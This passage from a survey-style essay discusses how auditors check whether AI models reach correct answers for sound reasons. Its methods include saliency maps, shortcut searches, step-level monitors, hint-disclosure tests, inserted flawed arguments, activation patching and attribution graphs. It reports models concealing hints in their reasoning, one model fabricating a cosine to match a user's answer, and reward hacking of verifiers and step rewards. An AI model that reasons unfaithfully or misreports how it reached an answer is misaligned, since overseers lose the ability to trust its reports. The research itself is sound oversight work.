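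|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both: x₁x₂ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Averages them: (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Needs only one: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The maps are identical, but removing the tag changes one answer and not the other. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods, such as integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the model's output and whose map for a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. For reasonably flexible models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying shortcuts. Running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can do better.

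Some saliency maps hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it traces the output back to the input, stayed almost the same. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, were soon unrelated to the original ones.

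In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Some of the resulting maps still looked like plausible explanations. The output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network, also looked like a plausible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The weight test therefore doesn't show which method is best, but an auditor should still distrust any map that stays the same when the audited model's weights are randomized.

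Attribution maps are least reliable when the auditor doesn't know what shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested three types of explanation, including attribution maps, on models trained to rely on planted shortcuts. None was effective if the user did not know the shortcut, especially when it was hard to see, as with a blurred background. Attribution maps also raised false alarms about models that did not use the shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may work after all, but its measure compares models with and without a shortcut, and an auditor with one suspect model usually has no clean model for comparison.

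A shortcut is by definition correlated with the label, and usually with the genuine feature too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves in Lean that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models may rely on the correlated features to different degrees, so a ranking that is faithful to each model cannot stay the same across all of them. The result matters less to an auditor examining one fixed model who does not need stability.

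### Searching for shortcuts automatically

In the horse case, the map provided a suspicion and the edited photographs confirmed it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both steps for text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false.
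2. A program keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. Another language model rewrites sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct label.
4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

Step 4 matters because a pattern in the data need not influence the classifier. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, learned from the same MNLI data, but Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and only six for RoBERTa. They confirmed none for classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

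*SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a similar automatic search for unexpected associations in vision-language models, which take both images and text. These tools replace the auditor's guess with many more guesses from a language model. *UNMASK* still cannot find a pattern that the language model does not propose or cannot express as a line of code.

### Shortcuts in current models

HANS is no longer a good measure of what leading language models can do. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models, including Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on natural language inference. They deleted all the nouns, which leaves many examples that people find difficult or impossible to judge. The models that answer without reasoning first kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models.

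The models might have memorized MNLI, which is old and widely copied. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new examples from recent Wikipedia text. They had some written in MNLI's style and others without its best-known cues, such as a "not" that gives away a contradiction. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style examples (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). With only nouns and verbs left, which removes words like "not", the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way, so the models do use the cues.

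But every model also scored between 93% and 98% on the complete sentences without cues. These results do not fit the older picture of a model that has learned a shortcut instead of the task, although the new examples are easier than MNLI and do not target word overlap as HANS does. The older picture still fits some models fine-tuned for the task. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), such models answered that the conclusion follows for 94.7% of HANS examples, when it actually follows for 50%.

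When a model could solve an example using either the cue or the meaning, an auditor cannot tell from its correct answer whether it used one, the other or both. The agent that tried 5 first for both actions posed the same difficulty, because PA could prove its stored 5 in two ways.

In vision, the evidence for strong reliance on shortcuts is more recent. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions on which a feature of a photograph had misled GPT-4o. A model shown someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine, for instance, may answer that it is raining. To check each suspected feature, they generated ten images with it and ten without, and kept the question only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points higher on the images without it.

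None of the 15 models tested answered more than 37.9% of the original questions correctly, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. The low scores are partly due to the test using questions that GPT-4o had already failed. All 15 models are also now old. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score from 16% to 42%.

Vision-language models can also answer without using the image. *Chimera* (2025) puts the effect of superficial language cues at about 15% in open models, and somewhat less in larger ones. Some benchmarks make this easy. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) found that "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions in one benchmark. Another benchmark asks which of two objects is closer, and the books are the right answer to 60 of the 64 questions that mention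 them.

Shortcuts can also come from the program that grades a model's answers during training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies reasoning models that are supposed to infer general rules from examples. It detects shortcuts by checking whether a model's behavior stays the same under changes that should make no difference. The test identifies a shortcut from behavior alone, so it cannot determine whether the model works the shortcut out explicitly in its reasoning.

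## Reading the steps behind a language model's correct answer

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can check it step by step, much like a proof. But a written solution can reach the right answer even when some of its steps are false, whereas one invalid line makes a formal proof fail. An auditor can first ask whether the written steps are a good argument for the answer, which is a separate question from whether they caused it.

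This check looks for false steps in a solution. It would have missed the fault in Agent 0-0, whose proof contained no false line. Language models' solutions often contain false steps, and the difficulty is deciding which ones matter.

### Labelling the first false step

In step-level checking, a reader judges a numbered solution step by step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, applied this method to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. For each solution, they independently labeled whether the final answer was correct and which step, if any, first stated something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as an error, and neither does leaving a step unjustified, but a false statement within a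 dropped approach does.

Annotators were asked to identify the first false step, not the step most responsible for the answer, because the latter requires a second and less reliable judgement. In an example from their instructions, step 2 of a solution drops a body from a height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem, and step 7 makes a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer. A reader can find the first false step by comparing step 2 with the problem, but would have to follow both mistakes through to the end to identify step 7 as the one that mattered.

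Annotators often disagree even about which step is the first false one. In a pilot study, six annotators each labelled the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where the first error was. Yeadon and colleagues think agreement on the most responsible step would be lower, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

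For the main study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 questions, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists labelled 174 of them. Separately, two AI models labelled all 237 through a debate. On the solutions that both groups labelled, the physicists and the two AI models agreed on the answer for 95.6% and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both groups named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which group had proposed which label.

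130 solutions had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer with an error in the reasoning. These 24 are the most interesting for an auditor, but their labels are the least certain because the lead author had to decide 16 of those labels.

### What monitors gain from knowing the answer

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the solutions to eight AI monitors, models that read a solution and report whether and where it goes wrong. The monitors ranged from older open models to Fable 5. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of clean solutions it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. When the monitors weren't given the correct answer, they averaged 0.637, with individual scores from 0.525 to 0.844. The lowest-scoring monitor caught 97% of the flawed solutions, but only because it flagged nearly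 every solution.

When the monitors also received the correct answer, their average rose to 0.796. Almost all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a reasoning error, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3), which is not evidence of better detection and doesn't establish a decline. The monitors' instructions included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

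A monitor given the correct answer can tell that a solution with a wrong answer is flawed without reading the reasoning. A rule that only compared the two answers would have scored 0.888 on these solutions, higher than any monitor without the correct answer, but would have caught none of the 24 flawed solutions that reached the correct answer. The monitors also improved much less at locating the error than at flagging flawed solutions. They correctly identified the first wrong step in 38% of flawed solutions, up from 26%.

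To test this explanation, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and lied to seven of the monitors about the correct answer. When told that a solution's own wrong answer was correct, the monitors flagged these solutions at a rate 66 percentage points lower than when given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor without an answer had found exactly the right step. Monitors passed 2 of these solutions when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

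Conversely, flagging rose by 58 points when the supposedly correct answer contradicted a clean solution, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step before the conclusion. The monitors were reporting errors in sound reasoning to explain a disagreement about the answer. This could easily happen in ordinary use, since Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely.

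Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, found similar results with other models and problems. They asked four models to find faulty steps of three kinds, with and without the correct answer. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, having the answer made no significant difference.

### Containing an error and resting on one

Yeadon and colleagues also sorted the 24 solutions by what the error did to the argument.

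| Where the error was | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned attempt, or in a claim the solution later repaired | 8 | The solution gives the rank of a matrix as 1, then calculates it correctly |
| In a claim the answer did not need | 7 | The solution misdescribes the phase of a wave, but the question asks for its amplitude |
| In a calculation whose result was unaffected | 7 | The same wrong factor appears twice, and the two multiply to 1 |
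| In the argument for the answer | 2 | The two cases below |

One of the last two questions asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is placed on the bridge of a violin. The model argued that the amplitude decreases and answered "down". This was correct, but only because the mute's extra mass also lowers the frequency. The other asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the values above zero come in identical pairs. The two relevant values differ slightly, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

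A solution contains an error if any step is false. It rests on an error if correcting the false step would leave the answer without a valid argument. By this standard, all 24 solutions contain an error, but only two rest on one. A stricter auditor might also count the seven calculations, for a total of nine, because the written derivation passes through a false line before reaching the answer. In the other 15 solutions, the answer never depended on the mistake, so they are not cases of being right for the wrong reason.

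However, a count based on false steps can miss solutions without a good argument. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model that had learned mathematics from rewards for correct answers. They found six unsound ways it reached correct answers. In a "miracle step", the model gets lost and then writes down the correct result. In another, it checks a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares that it always holds. If the pattern does always hold, every statement in that solution is true, and the first-false-step rule would find nothing wrong because it excuses missing justifications.

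Mang and colleagues counted 131 faults, of which only 15 were errors that made no difference to the answer, such as finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x. In the physics study, by contrast, most of the errors were harmless. The two studies used very different models and definitions, and the figure of two in 237 may understate how many of the physics answers lacked a proper argument.

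### Why the rates differ

Two other studies found reasoning faults behind correct answers much more often. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) examined questions that a model should answer from supplied documents. They call a step unfaithful if the documents do not support it, whether or not the step caused the answer. Human annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 solutions and agreed closely on which steps were faithful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended with the correct answer.

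*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human annotators with a panel of AI models. Each model lists the defects it finds and rates their severity, and the panel then settles on a joint list. The panel reviewed 1,920 solutions that the model Nemotron 3 Super had written for the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The 80% of solutions with a correct answer had an average of 0.99 defects each, of which 0.17 were fatal. Those with a wrong answer averaged 4.86, of which 2.31 were fatal.

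A fatal defect is roughly one the answer depends on, so these averages fit the pattern in the physics solutions, where most errors in solutions with correct answers were harmless. But humans did not check the panel's severity ratings, and Wang and colleagues warn against taking its verdicts at face value.

The table compares the three studies on the same measure.

| Task | What counted as a fault | Who decided | Faulty solutions with a correct answer |
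|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions | A false statement | Physicists and AI models, with the lead author settling disputes | 24 of 107 (22%) |
| Questions about supplied documents | A claim the documents do not support | Human annotators | 49.5% |
| AIME problems | A defect of at least minor severity | A panel of AI models | 505 of 877 (58%) |

Several differences between the studies help to explain these figures:

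- **Definition.** If a model recalls a true fact that is not in the documents, Pham, Le and Luu's rule counts the step as unfaithful. A true fact is unlikely to spoil the answer.
- **Selection.** They chose solutions on which AI judges had disagreed, to make the test hard. This probably left out many obvious mistakes, which are the ones most likely to lead to a wrong answer.
- **Length.** The AIME solutions averaged about 154 steps, while the flawed physics solutions typically had 10 to 13. A long solution has more room for a stray false statement, and more room to correct it.
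- **Overall accuracy.** Nemotron was right 80% of the time. Even if the panel had flagged its solutions at random, about 80% of the flagged ones would have had correct answers.

How often correct solutions contain unsound reasoning also depends on how easily a model can guess the answer. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge to look for unsound reasoning in one model's correct solutions. The judge flagged 15.5% of the solutions on the 2024 AIME and 10.9% on the 2025 AIME, but 45.7% on a multiple-choice science test. When people checked 20 correct solutions from each test, they found unsound reasoning in 4, 1 and 10, respectively.

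### Grading proofs instead of answers

An auditor can also ask an expert to judge the whole argument, including what it leaves out. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports marks of correct or incorrect from 13 experts, most of them former mathematical olympiad competitors, on more than 5,000 proofs by AI models. The instructions specified which omissions were acceptable. About a tenth of the proofs were each marked by two experts, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each expert errs independently with probability p, two experts are both right or both wrong with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives an error rate of about 5%.

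On a set of 112 problems with final answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found the correct answer about equally often. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost about 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%. Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the comparison shows that models with similar scores for answers can differ widely in how often they also give a valid proof.

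Expert grading is expensive, so researchers would like AI models to do it. Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with the experts' verdicts 89.3% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. They also tested eight AI graders with and without the official solution, and it made no significant difference to any of them. Similarly, having the correct answer hardly helped the physics monitors check reasoning.

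AI graders do less well when they have to give partial credit. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting errors in correct solutions to olympiad problems. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7, giving the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 AI models tested matched the experts on the main measures of agreement.

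To award partial credit, a grader has to decide how much of the proof survives an error, which requires telling whether the proof depends on the error or merely contains it. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that when a proof depends on a false general claim, a grader built on o3 often treats the problem as a missing justification and gives partial credit, although the whole method fails. The grader also gives too much credit to proofs with an impressive structure and technical vocabulary, without checking that the conditions they need hold. A proof assistant would not make these mistakes, but someone would first have to translate the proof into its formal language.

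### Rewarding correct steps

Many reasoning models learn by trial and error, with a reward for each correct final answer, so a solution that is correct by luck gets the same reward as a sound one. Ding and colleagues found unsound reasoning in 20–40% of the correct solutions from three models. When they trained a model with rewards for answers alone, its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its correct solutions had unsound reasoning throughout training.

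They then changed the reward so that a correct answer with unsound reasoning received 0, while a correct answer with sound reasoning still received 1 and a wrong answer −1. They used a separate AI model to classify the reasoning as sound or unsound. In a larger model, this reduced the share of correct answers with unsound reasoning from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 AIME and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the 2025 AIME, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on the multiple-choice test. The model also answered more questions correctly.

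Pham and colleagues found a similar effect when models answered questions about documents. In their smallest model, rewards for answers alone raised accuracy but lowered the score for faithfulness to the documents from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised the faithfulness score to 74.6 and further improved accuracy. The extra reward produced smaller gains in the two larger models.

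Better training can also change which errors remain. Mang and colleagues rewarded a model for its whole solution, using a checklist for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 in a model rewarded for answers alone to 50 in theirs, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. They attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small slips. An auditor who only counted solutions containing an error would miss much of this improvement, because the rise in these smaller errors would partly offset the fall in miracle steps.

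How well this kind of training works depends on who or what judges the steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that models that score steps tend to overrate plausible but incorrect steps. This does more harm than rejecting a correct step, because training then reinforces the bad reasoning.

The usual way to label steps automatically has the same weakness. A program takes a solution up to a certain step, has a model finish it many times, and labels the step good if enough attempts reach the correct answer. As *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out, a false step can pass because the model corrects it later. The label therefore measures whether the model can recover from a step, not whether the step is true. The paper proposes having a language model look for such corrections and no longer counting those attempts in the step's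 favor.

A model can also learn to exploit a reward for correct steps. Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of its steps that came before the first error, and it learned to write down only the steps it was very confident about. Its solutions then contained fewer false steps for a judge to find, but they left out the parts of the argument that most needed checking.

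## Editing a model's reasoning and tracing its internal computation

A language model can write a sound argument for its answer even though something else produced the answer. Checking the argument's steps won't reveal this. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it produced the answer, which is different from being faithful to supplied documents. An auditor can test whether the reasoning produced the answer by changing the prompt or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, or by examining the model's internal computation.

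Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) edited prompts to favor a particular answer, for example by adding a suggestion from a supposed expert. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that these additions influenced the models' answers, but the written explanations never mentioned them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the reasoning instead, either cutting it short or inserting a mistake and letting the model continue. In one algebra problem, they changed 24% to 20% in an early step, and the model no longer gave the correct answer. Having the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of science questions.

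### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models disclose an influence on their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged using it. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

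Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and more explicit hints. One hint was that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, and another supposedly came from a stolen answer key. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. An AI judge found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that the clearer hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference.

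The measured rate also depends on how acknowledgments are judged. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of AI models, found acknowledgments in 82.6% of cases. The two methods differed most on the professor hint, where the AI judge found a rate of 53.9% and the keyword method found 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, even if the model then argued as if the professor's opinion had made no difference, while the AI judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on that opinion.

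All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so an auditor could catch many of these cases by checking the answer. Use of a correct hint is harder to detect. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model may reach the right answer by using a correct hint it doesn't disclose. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. DeepSeek-R1 is now an old model, but the result suggests that disclosure may be rarest when the answer gives an auditor no reason for suspicion.

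A model's written steps may have affected its answer even if they never mention the hint it was given. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples in which the hint changes the reasoning without appearing in it. In one, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which supports the hinted answer. The hint may have led to that step, and the step to the answer. Counting how often a model acknowledges hints measures how often it discloses their influence, but doesn't test whether its written steps affected the answer.

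### Inserting a flawed argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests the steps more directly by placing a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue as if it had written the argument itself. The benchmark has 7,186 items on code, mathematics, logic, tables, medical abstracts, law and paper reviews. An AI model wrote the flawed arguments, and another removed 1,313 unsuitable items from the original 8,499. Human reviewers approved 90% of a sample, but only 75% of its mathematics items and 65% of its code items.

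One item is to count the diagonals of a regular octagon. Its eight corners form 28 pairs, 8 of which are sides, leaving 20 diagonals. The flawed argument includes the false claim that the 28 pairs contain each side twice, and it arrives at the formula n(n − 4)/2, which gives 16.

The test compares the model's original output with its output after the insertion. A passage's stance is the answer it supports. Han and colleagues define two conditions:

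- **Stance consistency.** Each part of an output supports the same answer as the part before it, or explicitly identifies what was wrong with that part. In the edited output, the chain begins with the inserted argument.
- **Causal influence.** The insertion changes the stance of the model's reasoning, its final answer, or both.

The model counts as faithful on an item only if both outputs are consistent and the insertion has a causal influence. The test includes an item only if the inserted argument supports a different answer from the model's original reasoning. Suppose a model originally reasons its way to 20 diagonals and answers 20. The definitions then give these verdicts:

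| What the model does after the insertion | Consistent? | Causal influence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers 16 | yes | yes | faithful |
| Points out the flaw and answers 20 | yes | no | unfaithful |
| Reasons to 20 without mentioning the flaw and answers 20 | no | no | unfaithful |
| Continues reasoning to 16 but answers 20 without explanation | no | yes | unfaithful |

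Across twelve open models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and averaged 24% on code, 28% on mathematics and 70% on law. The most common failure was inconsistency after the inserted argument. Models were usually consistent before it, with Qwen3-32B consistent 99% of the time. The 49.7% therefore describes how models handle an argument they didn't write, rather than how often their ordinary reasoning is unfaithful.

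Han and colleagues found little correlation between a model's accuracy and its faithfulness after adjusting for differences between models and tasks (0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). The study's design makes a positive correlation somewhat less likely, because a model that coherently follows the flawed argument counts as faithful but gets the answer wrong.

### When the model rightly rejects the flaw

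The second row of the table counts as unfaithful, even though it describes what a careful reasoner should do. In a published example that seems to fit this row, a model made by Nvidia first found that the shortest distance in a geometry problem was 4. The inserted argument gave 16. The model responded that the problem required the distance, not its square, and returned to 4. By the formula, the insertion had no causal influence, because the model ended with the same reasoning and answer.

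A DeepSeek model accepted a flawed argument about how many groups of a certain kind exist and answered 2, when the correct number is 3. Han and colleagues present this output as faithful but incorrect. In another example they call faithful, a model openly rejects an inserted argument about the admissibility of a confession. However, their formula counts such a correction as faithful only if the corrected reasoning or answer differs from the model's original one, so it excludes cases where the model returns to its original position.

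Failures of causal influence account for 54% of the unfaithful mathematics cases, and they can include open corrections as well as silent ones. Han and colleagues also found that adding reinforcement learning to two fine-tuned models lowered their scores from 60.1% to 46.3% and from 61.4% to 50.9%. They suggest that rewarding correct answers weakens the link between reasoning and answer. But the scores could also have fallen partly because the models got better at recovering from a bad argument.

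*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) treats an agent's recovery from an altered reasoning step as evidence that its written reasoning doesn't affect its answer. Khanzadeh reversed the first step of an agent's reasoning and counted a violation if the answer stayed nearly the same, which happened in 77% of 30 cases. The agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it. It had to use the text to do that, so it is odd to conclude that the text had no effect.

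Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupt one step of a model's reasoning and distinguish whether the model silently ignores the error, corrects it openly, or follows it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of error explains little of this variation. Changes to numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic.

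Two human annotators agreed in all 500 sampled cases on whether the model had followed the error. Determining how a model had recovered was much harder. The share of recoveries that the AI judge classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. An auditor can therefore count how often an inserted error spreads, but should be cautious about any figure that depends on distinguishing silent recovery from open correction.

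Even if a model silently recovers from an edited step, it may have used the original step. It still has the question and can work out the answer another way, just as a proof-searching agent may find a different proof when an auditor blocks the one it used. A changed answer is also weak evidence that the model relied on the step's content, because the edit may have affected the answer only by disrupting the usual format. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that this disruption made a model seem much more dependent on its reasoning than it was. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler text showed a real but modest dependence on the content.

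### Predicting answers to altered questions

Faithful reasoning should also help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a test:

1. A model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. The same model answers an altered version of the question.
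3. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the altered version.
4. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is correct.

For comparison, another simulator makes the prediction without seeing the reasoning. Suppose the original question includes a professor's opinion and the altered version leaves it out. If the reasoning identifies the opinion as the deciding factor, a simulator that sees the reasoning should predict that the answer will change. If the opinion made no difference, the reasoning should not identify it as a factor.

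Hase and Potts then use the test for training. When a model's reasoning misleads the simulator, the model rewrites the reasoning, for example to state that it followed the professor. If the new version leads the simulator to the right prediction, the model learns to write reasoning more like the new version and less like the original. The training discourages the model from hiding that it followed the professor, but not from following the professor.

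For questions with such cues, Hase and Potts score the predictions by

√(true positive rate × true negative rate),

where a positive is a case in which the cue changed the answer. Training raised this score by about 35 points. It raised the accuracy of predictions about more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least", by only 2 points. The benefit also didn't carry over to cues that argue against an option instead of for it. The training seems to have taught the models to report a particular kind of influence, with much less effect on how well their reasoning explains their other choices.

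A model can pass this test and still have a bad reason. If Agent 0-0 could describe its own rule accurately, it might report that it takes action 2 whenever that action has a payoff of at least 0. A simulator could then correctly predict that the agent would ignore a payoff of 15 for action 1. The report would be faithful, and it would show that the agent never compared the payoffs of the two actions.

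### Activation patching

All these tests rely on the model's input or output text. An auditor with access to the model's internals can change its computation without changing the text. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Activations are the numbers at each layer, and activation patching copies some of them from one run of the model into another.

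*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses chains of made-up facts. In an invented example of the procedure, the prompt states that Blick's teacher is Dorn, Dorn's neighbor is Fesk, and Marl's neighbor is Tuvo. The model must name the neighbor of Blick's teacher.

1. Run the model normally. It writes "Step 1: Dorn" and answers "Fesk".
2. Change the prompt so that Blick's teacher is Marl. The model now writes "Step 1: Marl" and would answer "Tuvo".
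3. Save the activations at the word "Marl", at one chosen layer.
4. Run the original prompt again. When the model reaches "Dorn" in its reasoning, replace the activations at that layer with the saved ones.
5. Let the model continue. If it answers "Tuvo", the activations at step 1 carried the content that determined the answer.

The written step reads "Dorn" throughout. Requiring the answer "Tuvo" is stricter than looking for any change, since a clumsy intervention could change the answer just by damaging the computation.

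In Qwen3-4B, patching a step in this way produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time. Patching at random positions did so 11.3% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never did. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the text of the same steps, they got the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps. This is plausible, because a model given an altered step may follow the new text. But a patch can fail for technical reasons, such as when the two names have different lengths, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

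The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps, with an overall rate of 54.8%. Its rate fell from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Both models are small, and looking up facts in order practically requires intermediate steps, so the results may not carry over to mathematics or code.

### Attribution graphs

Patching tests a step that the auditor has already picked out. An attribution graph is meant to show how a model got from its prompt to its output without requiring the auditor to guess the route. Unlike an attribution map, which scores only the parts of the input, it includes the stages in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method, which works roughly as follows:

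1. Train a substitute for the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. The substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, produces similar outputs using features, units that researchers can often match to a recognizable idea.
2. Put the substitute into the model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a version made for a single prompt adds back the substitute's errors, so that it preserves the original outputs.
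3. Calculate the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error term on later features and on the output. These effects are the links in the graph.
4. Group related features and follow the strongest links from the prompt to the answer.
5. Change some of the features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and answered 4. The written steps look like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a value that would give 4 when multiplied by 5.

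For comparison, the researchers asked a similar question with the square root of 0.64 in place of the cosine. The model again wrote 0.8, but this time the graph showed it calculating the root. The written steps had the same form in both cases, and only the internal trace showed in which case the model had actually done the calculation.

The cosine of 23423 (in radians) is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3, and anyone with a calculator could have found the mistake. If the user had suggested 3, the model might have reached the correct answer by working backward to an equally invented cosine. The model took a conclusion from the user and supplied a step to support it. This differs from a backward proof, in which we reason from an agent's action to a fault in the agent.

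### How complete the traces are

The Anthropic researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph describes the substitute, which only approximates the model, and its error terms stand for unexplained computation. The final step, changing features and watching the output, is therefore essential. Jia and Mu add that the method takes a lot of work and has so far covered only individual examples.

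*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model whose true computation was known. A transcoder reproduced the model's output but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links. Training encourages this because it penalizes the use of many features. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where two types of transcoder sometimes suggest very different routes to the same output. This is a serious flaw for an auditor, who needs to know the route to tell whether a model calculated the cosine or worked back from the answer.

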